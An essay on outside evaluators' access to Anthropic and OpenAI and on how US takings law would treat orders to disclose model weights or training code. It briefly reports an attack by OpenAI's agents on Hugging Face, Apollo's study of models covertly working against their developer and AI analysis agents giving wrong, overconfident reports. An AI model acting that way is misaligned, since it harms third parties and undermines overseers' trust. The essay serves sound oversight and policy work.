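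This works well when both sides can write down the question in advance, such as how many items in a secret set of biology questions a model answers correctly. It works poorly for an open investigation, because an evaluator who gets a surprising score will want to read the answers and try something else, and each new program needs the developer's agreement. A program that released full answers would leave the model as open to imitation as an API does.

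The hardware is not perfectly secure either. In October 2025 university researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. The location therefore still matters, because the weights are safer in the developer's data centre but the evaluator's questions are more exposed there, and the reverse is true in the evaluator's building. The nonprofit OpenMined has run an enclave test with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, using a small, old public model in place of Claude.

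### METR's team inside Anthropic

The most extensive inspection arrangements so far are voluntary. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic's employees may otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported.

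Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share the architecture after an internal review if the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work.

METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing information. This partly addresses a problem with California's SB 53, under which no outsider checks a developer's redactions. METR had already done such a check on a smaller scale. Its *Updated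 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of an Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public one.

Other evaluators face tighter limits than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also defined a middle tier, whose members can publish without approval but have less access than METR.

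These terms followed a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who said that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

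### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the task, they can use saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms vary considerably, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out from the organisations' announcements:

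| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
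| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if no document supports it.

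### Who decides what the assessors see

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

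OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz considers the agreements a broken promise but still welcomes them, because the four organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to give them access.

An assessor's right to describe the limits of its assessment is valuable, but it can describe only the limits it knows about, and it may not know that a document is missing. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had this difficulty when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They noticed the gaps by comparing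 records, which is much easier with broad access than with a prepared folder. On this point Anthropic's arrangement is clearly better than OpenAI's, although METR still has to take Anthropic's word about the architecture.

More access could also leave people with more material than they can read. The Hugging Face investigators had so many transcripts that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

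The investigators edited their report after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Access alone is enough to create this pressure, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite its authors back. Money does not seem to have been the reason. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models.

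Bank examiners and the NRC's resident inspectors can inspect without an invitation. The AI companies' main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed in September 2026. It calls for independent evaluation but does not specify what evaluators may see or publish, and President Trump has described it only as "morally binding".

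## How the precedents apply to an order to hand over weights or training code

A government that wanted more access than developers offer voluntarily would have to order it. No court has ruled on an order to hand over model weights or training code, so predictions have to rely on cases about other secrets.

### What the earlier cases share and where they differ

| Secret | What the government could do | Did the owner get a licence in return? | Result |
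|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor designs (*Westinghouse*, 1977) | Publish them if the public interest outweighed the harm | Yes | The owner lost |
| Pesticide data (*Monsanto*, 1984) | Publish the data or reuse it for rivals | Yes | Compensation only where officials broke an explicit promise |
| Cigarette ingredients (*Reilly*, 2002) | Publish them | No | The owners won |
| Drug price reports (*Stolfi*, 2025) | Publish them if the public interest required it | No | The owners lost; Supreme Court petition pending |
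| Drug specifications (*Vanda*, 2025) | Require rivals to meet them | Yes | The owner lost; appeal pending |
| Training data summaries (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026) | Make the developer publish them | No | No preliminary injunction; appeal pending |

All these owners objected to the publication of their secrets or to rivals' use of them. Secrecy alone did not entitle any of them to withhold information from a regulator that would keep it confidential. Even the tobacco companies, which won the most, had already given Texas nearly the same lists because Texas could not publish them.

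Owners with a licence lost unless officials had broken an explicit promise. Courts have disagreed about owners without a licence. The First Circuit protected the tobacco companies' expectations of secrecy, while the Ninth Circuit thought Oregon's drug makers had little reason to expect it.

The Supreme Court left Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government, whereas the First Circuit blocked the Massachusetts law. Musser attributes the First Circuit's ruling to the tobacco companies having no way to claim compensation. He counts it as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

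### What copying changes

A rival that obtained one of the older industrial secrets could not profit from it right away. A drug recipe requires a factory and a regulator's approval, and a reactor design requires a plant that takes years to build. Model weights require only computers, which anyone can rent. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 terabytes, would fit in the memory of sixteen AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, a thief could run the model around the clock for about $420,000 a year.

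Some thieves would not even pay for computing power. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes criminals and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there. John Hultquist, a senior Google threat analyst, said one case involved a Chinese espionage group.

Stolen access to a model is a smaller problem than stolen weights. LB.ua reports that underground sellers offer access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97 percent, and that some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec ran a decoy AI service that received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’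 expense* (2026).

Victims of these attacks can change a key, close a server or ban an account, but the owner of stolen weights can do nothing comparable and may not notice the theft, because its own file is still there. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once people can run a model themselves.

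### An order to publish the weights

Suppose a Californian developer called Farrow released a model in 2025. It sells access to the model but keeps the weights secret, and a buyer would pay $10 billion for them. In 2027 Congress passes a law on advanced AI, and in 2028 Farrow releases a second model. The law might contain any of four orders, the harshest of which would make Farrow publish its weights.

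Farrow would first argue that the order is a per se taking under the "total wipeout" rule, and weights would test that rule about as well as any trade secret could. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Monsanto* that after disclosure "the holder of the trade secret has lost his property interest in the data".

xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Oregon drug-price case, adds a comparison with *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). The government had taken over some unfinished boats, which made the suppliers' liens on them unenforceable. The Court required compensation because the suppliers had property before and none afterwards.

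*Monsanto* is the main obstacle to a per se claim, because the Court applied the *Penn Central* factors there. xAI replies that the Court analysed every takings claim that way in 1984. That is wrong, because in 1982 the Court had announced a per se rule for permanent physical occupation, in a case about cable television equipment on an apartment building. But the Court did not reject a per se rule for trade secrets that lose all their value, since it did not extend that rule to land regulation until 1992. Judge Selya favoured a per se approach in the tobacco case, the Ninth Circuit refused one, and no court has considered one for weights.

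Farrow would have a strong case under *Penn Central* anyway:

- **Economic harm.** The loss would be close to total. The government could say that Farrow might still earn money by hosting the model, as open-weight developers do. But under *Monsanto* an owner's continued use is irrelevant.
- **Investment-backed expectations.** When Farrow trained its 2025 model, trade secret law protected the weights and no statute hinted at publication. By 2028 it would have had notice.
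- **Character of the action.** Publication would give the whole asset to every competitor, including foreign ones.

On the question in the *Stolfi* petition, xAI argues that even companies in heavily regulated industries can expect secrecy, because pesticide makers won protection after decades of regulation. xAI omits that Monsanto had no claim for its oldest data, partly because its industry was so heavily regulated. AI developers were not heavily regulated in 2025, though they might be by 2028.

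A court would very probably find a taking of the 2025 weights, but it would probably not stop publication if Farrow could sue the United States for payment afterwards. A state that issued the same order without providing compensation would risk an injunction. The result for the 2028 model is much less certain. *Monsanto* suggests that Farrow accepted the terms, while *Horne* suggests that selling an ordinary product is not a favour for which government can demand property in return.

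### An order to send an agency a copy

Farrow would compare a demand for a confidential copy to the seizure of raisins in *Horne*, and the government would answer that Farrow still has its weights. The government made a similar argument in 2026 while defending Medicare's drug price negotiations. In its brief, quoted in IPWatchdog's *U.S. Government Says SCOTUS Should Skip Pharma Companies’ Challenge* (2026), it argued that the programme was not a physical taking because it did not "compel the surrender" of property and owners could still possess it. The Third Circuit had ruled for the government, and in May the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drug Companies Spurned by Supreme Court on Price Negotiation Law* (2026). The denial leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

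The argument only partly fits a copied file, because possession matters most for goods such as pills, while the value of a trade secret lies in excluding others. Patent law may offer a closer comparison. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, a law firm's analysis of a dispute over Harvard's patents, suggests that Harvard could claim full market value if the government took ownership, but that a compulsory non-exclusive licence would need a different analysis. An agency's copy is more like the licence, since Farrow could still sell access.

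How the agency used the copy would therefore matter. Running safety tests would leave Farrow's business intact. Farrow would have a much better claim if officials used the model for their own office work to avoid paying for it, or relied on it to help approve a rival's product. Monsanto won protection against publication of its data and against some internal reuse.

Under *Penn Central*, the economic harm would be small unless the copy leaked, and no court has decided whether an increased risk of theft counts as harm. Farrow would have trouble basing its expectations on the claim that submission to a regulator is unheard of, since drug makers give the FDA their recipes. The safety purpose would also favour the government. But Farrow has no licence, and the Third Circuit suspected in *Westinghouse* that the government would have to pay if a court compelled a company to produce its secrets.

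Much would depend on how Congress drafted the confidentiality clause. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* contrasts the strict confidentiality rule for FDA files with a statute that lets accident investigators publish data even if it contains trade secrets. It also cites a 2023 appeals court decision holding that general promises of "transparency" do not destroy a company's expectation of confidentiality.

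A court would probably uphold an order to hand over a copy if the order came with firm secrecy rules. Farrow would have a better chance of stopping it by arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, because a takings claim would normally lead only to compensation.

### An order to submit the training code

A per se claim over training code would be weaker still if the agency kept the code confidential, because code alone cannot be used to answer customers' questions. The economic harm is harder to judge, since leaked code would do less damage at first than leaked weights, but the damage might last longer.

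Officials could also reveal a method, such as Farrow's filter for dangerous data, without showing anyone the code. Vanda accused the FDA of this kind of disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) explains that the company lost partly because the FDA had proposed the dissolution limits itself. Vanda's patent application had already disclosed the details about impurities and particle size, and the judge thought competitors could estimate the dissolution rate by testing the drug.

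Farrow could avoid some of these problems by keeping dated records that show it invented the filter before it spoke to the agency. It would also have to check what its researchers had published, since a technique in a conference paper is no longer secret. Vanda's appeal was still pending in late November 2026, so the standard could change.

Publishing the code could also create a safety problem. Musser warns that even general information about how a developer collects data can help attackers plant manipulated examples online for the developer to pick up. Code that shows exactly what the developer's filters miss would help attackers more.

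Reactor vendors have had reason to expect disclosure since 1974, because the NRC has been able to demand their complete program listings since then. AI developers have no similar history of mandatory disclosure. The CFTC's failed attempt to obtain trading code does not help Farrow much, because an agency that withdraws a proposal has not promised never to demand the code. The character of the order would depend on how much of the code officials needed. A demand for the safety filters would be easier to defend than one for every optimisation that makes training cheaper.

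An order for confidential submission would probably survive a legal challenge, though a judge might narrow it if it came as a subpoena. Compensation would become a serious issue if officials gave Farrow's method to its rivals. *Vanda* left that question open for secrets a company had developed itself.

### An order to allow on-site tests

An order granting a right to enter Farrow's premises threatens its secrets least but fits one of the per se rules most closely. Such entry is a physical intrusion, like the union organisers' access to farms in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*. The majority limited its rule, however. Isolated trespasses are ordinary torts, some rights of entry have long been recognised in property law, and the government may require access as a condition of a benefit. For that last reason, health and safety inspections will generally not be takings.

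Justice Stephen Breyer doubted in dissent that these limits were clear enough. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, he listed inspections the new rule might threaten, including those of food products and preschools. In response, the majority relied on permits, licences and registrations, but Farrow has none. No court has decided whether an unlicensed AI developer falls within the exception.

Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring a licence for the most capable models and making reasonable inspection a condition of it. Officials could also test a model through a monitored connection, without entering the developer's building.

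The *Penn Central* factors favour the government. If a week of tests used 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each, the computing would cost $504,000, a tiny fraction of what the weights are worth. Anthropic and OpenAI already let in outside evaluators, so Farrow could not plausibly call inspection unworkable, though their cooperation is voluntary. The tests would also directly serve safety.

Farrow probably could not stop the inspections, but it could insist on a chance to take its objections to a judge before it faced a penalty, as hotel owners won in *Patel*. It could also ask for rules on the inspectors' tools and notes. If an inspector secretly copied the weights, Farrow would have a claim for that theft, but not for the inspection as a whole.

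### What a leak from an agency would cost

When government takes property, courts normally value it at what a willing buyer would have paid just beforehand. This is hard to apply to weights because developers usually sell access to a model rather than the model itself. Repeating the training run might cost Farrow $1 billion, but that is not what a buyer would pay for the weights. Farrow's lost profits would depend on when competitors would have caught up anyway.

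Even so, a rough calculation shows how much depends on how long the agency keeps the weights. The expected loss is the chance of a leak multiplied by the value of the weights. If an agency has a 1 percent chance of leaking Farrow's $10 billion weights in a year, the expected loss is $100 million. If newer models halve the weights' value each year and the agency keeps its copy for three years, the expected loss is about $175 million. If it deletes the copy after 30 days, the expected loss is about $8 million.

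The 1 percent is an assumption, and at 5 percent every figure would be five times as large. Intruders have reached confidential files at the European Medicines Agency, the SEC and the OCC since 2016. These breaches show that serious agencies can fail to protect confidential files, but three known cases among hundreds of agencies do not establish a rate.

If the agency collected six models like Farrow's from several companies, one breach could expose $60 billion worth of weights. The expected loss in the first year would be $600 million even if the larger collection attracted no additional attackers, and it would probably attract some.

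There is little public evidence on how often model weights are stolen. Two of the best-known leaks began with people who had received the files legitimately. Meta had given Llama to approved researchers before it spread online in 2023, and the French developer Mistral said in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. An order to hand weights over to an agency would also give more people legitimate access to the files.

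In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, and the highest top-priority operations by the most capable states. The levels are still a useful scale, but RAND wrote them before AI models became expert at finding software flaws, so a cheap attack that would have failed then may now succeed.

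*Certified Safe* (2024), an early proposal for the government to approve advanced AI models as it approves aircraft designs, recommended information and personnel security at the regulator itself. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumed that regulators have limited expertise and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. If that assumption is right for security, an agency should not be the first choice to hold a copy of the weights or code.

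### Who would pay after a leak

Farrow might recover nothing from the government after a theft. A takings claim requires an authorised government act, according to Crowell & Moring, and neither a hacker nor a dishonest employee acts with official authority. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims described the question in *Vanda* as covering disclosure that was "intentional or inadvertent", but the final ruling did not settle whether an accident could be a taking.

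Contract law would help only if Farrow had a real agreement with the agency. Vanda argued that the FDA's confidentiality rules amounted to an implied contract, and the judge dismissed that claim. Farrow would also have to sue within six years, the time limit for claims in that court. The judge refused to extend the limit for Vanda. Farrow could miss it, because a copy of its weights might circulate privately for years before anyone recognised it.

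The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington let a drug maker, Jerome Stevens, sue under the Act after it accused the FDA of posting its manufacturing secrets online. A suit over a hack would be harder, because the government could argue that its security spending was a policy choice, and the Act bars suits over policy choices. The Act also doesn't cover negligence by independent contractors, and agencies often rely on contractors to run their computers.

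Farrow could sue a competitor that knowingly used the stolen weights, if it could find the competitor and a court had jurisdiction. If Farrow won against the government, a central fund for court judgments would normally pay, so the agency that lost the weights might have little financial reason to protect them. Congress could change this by making the agency liable for any leak from its copy, and officials might then ask for fewer copies.

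### Emergencies and public health

Government does not always have to pay for property it takes or destroys in an emergency. In 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the US Army destroyed oil companies' storage terminals there. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it owed nothing for the terminals. States also have some freedom to act against hazards to health or other property. In 1928 the Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying them for the cedars' value.

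If Farrow's model were helping an attacker damage the power grid, these cases would support an order to shut it down or delete the weights. They would give less support to an order that let officials use the model for their own purposes, and a routine testing programme is not an emergency. Publication would rarely qualify as an emergency measure, since it would give more people access to the dangerous model. Massachusetts had a health reason to publish cigarette ingredients, but a court still struck down its law.

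The limits of these exceptions are unsettled. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a Texas woman's claim for compensation after police wrecked her house while pursuing a fugitive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had yet to decide whether government must pay for such damage. Musser thinks the exceptions might cover laws that require developers to share safety-testing information, but that only litigation can establish whether they do.

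### Musser's four proposals

The last of Musser's four proposals to legislators is that they be ready to defend disclosure laws in court on such grounds. He would prefer them to avoid the problem by relying less on disclosure. A law can set a numerical standard for a model's performance, or make developers liable for harm, without the government learning any secrets. That is good advice for weights, since a regulator could, without keeping a copy, test whether Farrow's model refuses to help with weapons. The advice is harder to follow where nobody knows the right standard, as with many catastrophic risks.

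Musser advises legislators who require disclosure to say clearly whether the agency may publish what it receives. If submission is a condition of a licence, he suggests not promising continued secrecy, so that officials can publish later if the public needs the information. This suits safety reports and test results, but it would be a mistake for weights, because it would weaken the owner's claim to give officials a power they should hardly ever use. Even Hattingh's proposed limit on redactions would let legislators exempt weights.

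Musser's remaining proposal is to let companies claim compensation without first suing in federal court. He points to pesticide arbitration and expects courts to be less likely to strike down a law with such a procedure. Arbitration over published weights could produce an award of billions of dollars, which few legislatures would want to risk. Arbitration would work better for safety methods. If officials required Farrow's rivals to adopt its data filter, those rivals could pay Farrow a share of the cost, as pesticide companies do for test data.

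### Weights that cloud companies already hold

Developers already keep weights on other companies' computers, as when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and Amazon and Google host Anthropic's. This does not end the trade secret, because a cloud company accepts a duty of confidence by contract. The developer also chooses the company, negotiates who pays for a breach and can move its business elsewhere, so cloud hosting does not show that Farrow's objections to an agency copy are exaggerated.

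The fact that hosts already hold the weights weakens any claim that one more custodian would be intolerable, but another copy still adds risk. Suppose three hosts each have an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 2.97 percent, and adding an agency with the same risk raises it to 3.94 percent. That increase of almost one percentage point amounts to nearly $100 million in expected loss at Farrow's valuation. Officials could avoid the added risk by testing the model in a data centre that already holds the weights.

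### Property claims and public danger

A more basic objection is that leaked weights matter because they endanger the public, not because a company loses money. Suppose a leak of Farrow's model had a 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that cost $1 trillion. If the chance of a leak were 1 percent a year, the expected public loss would be $100 million a year, as much as Farrow's own expected loss. Takings law would not count the public's loss, because it compensates only the owner.

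People disagree about how dangerous released weights are. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, but accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks". Both can be true because a model that helps defenders today may be too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but a later one may be strong enough.

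An owner's lawsuit is therefore an unreliable way to protect the public, because Farrow could settle or publish the weights itself. If Congress concluded that a particular model was too dangerous to release, it could require secrecy, as it did for nuclear weapons information. That rule would bind the agency and its contractors, and would also stop Farrow from giving the weights away.
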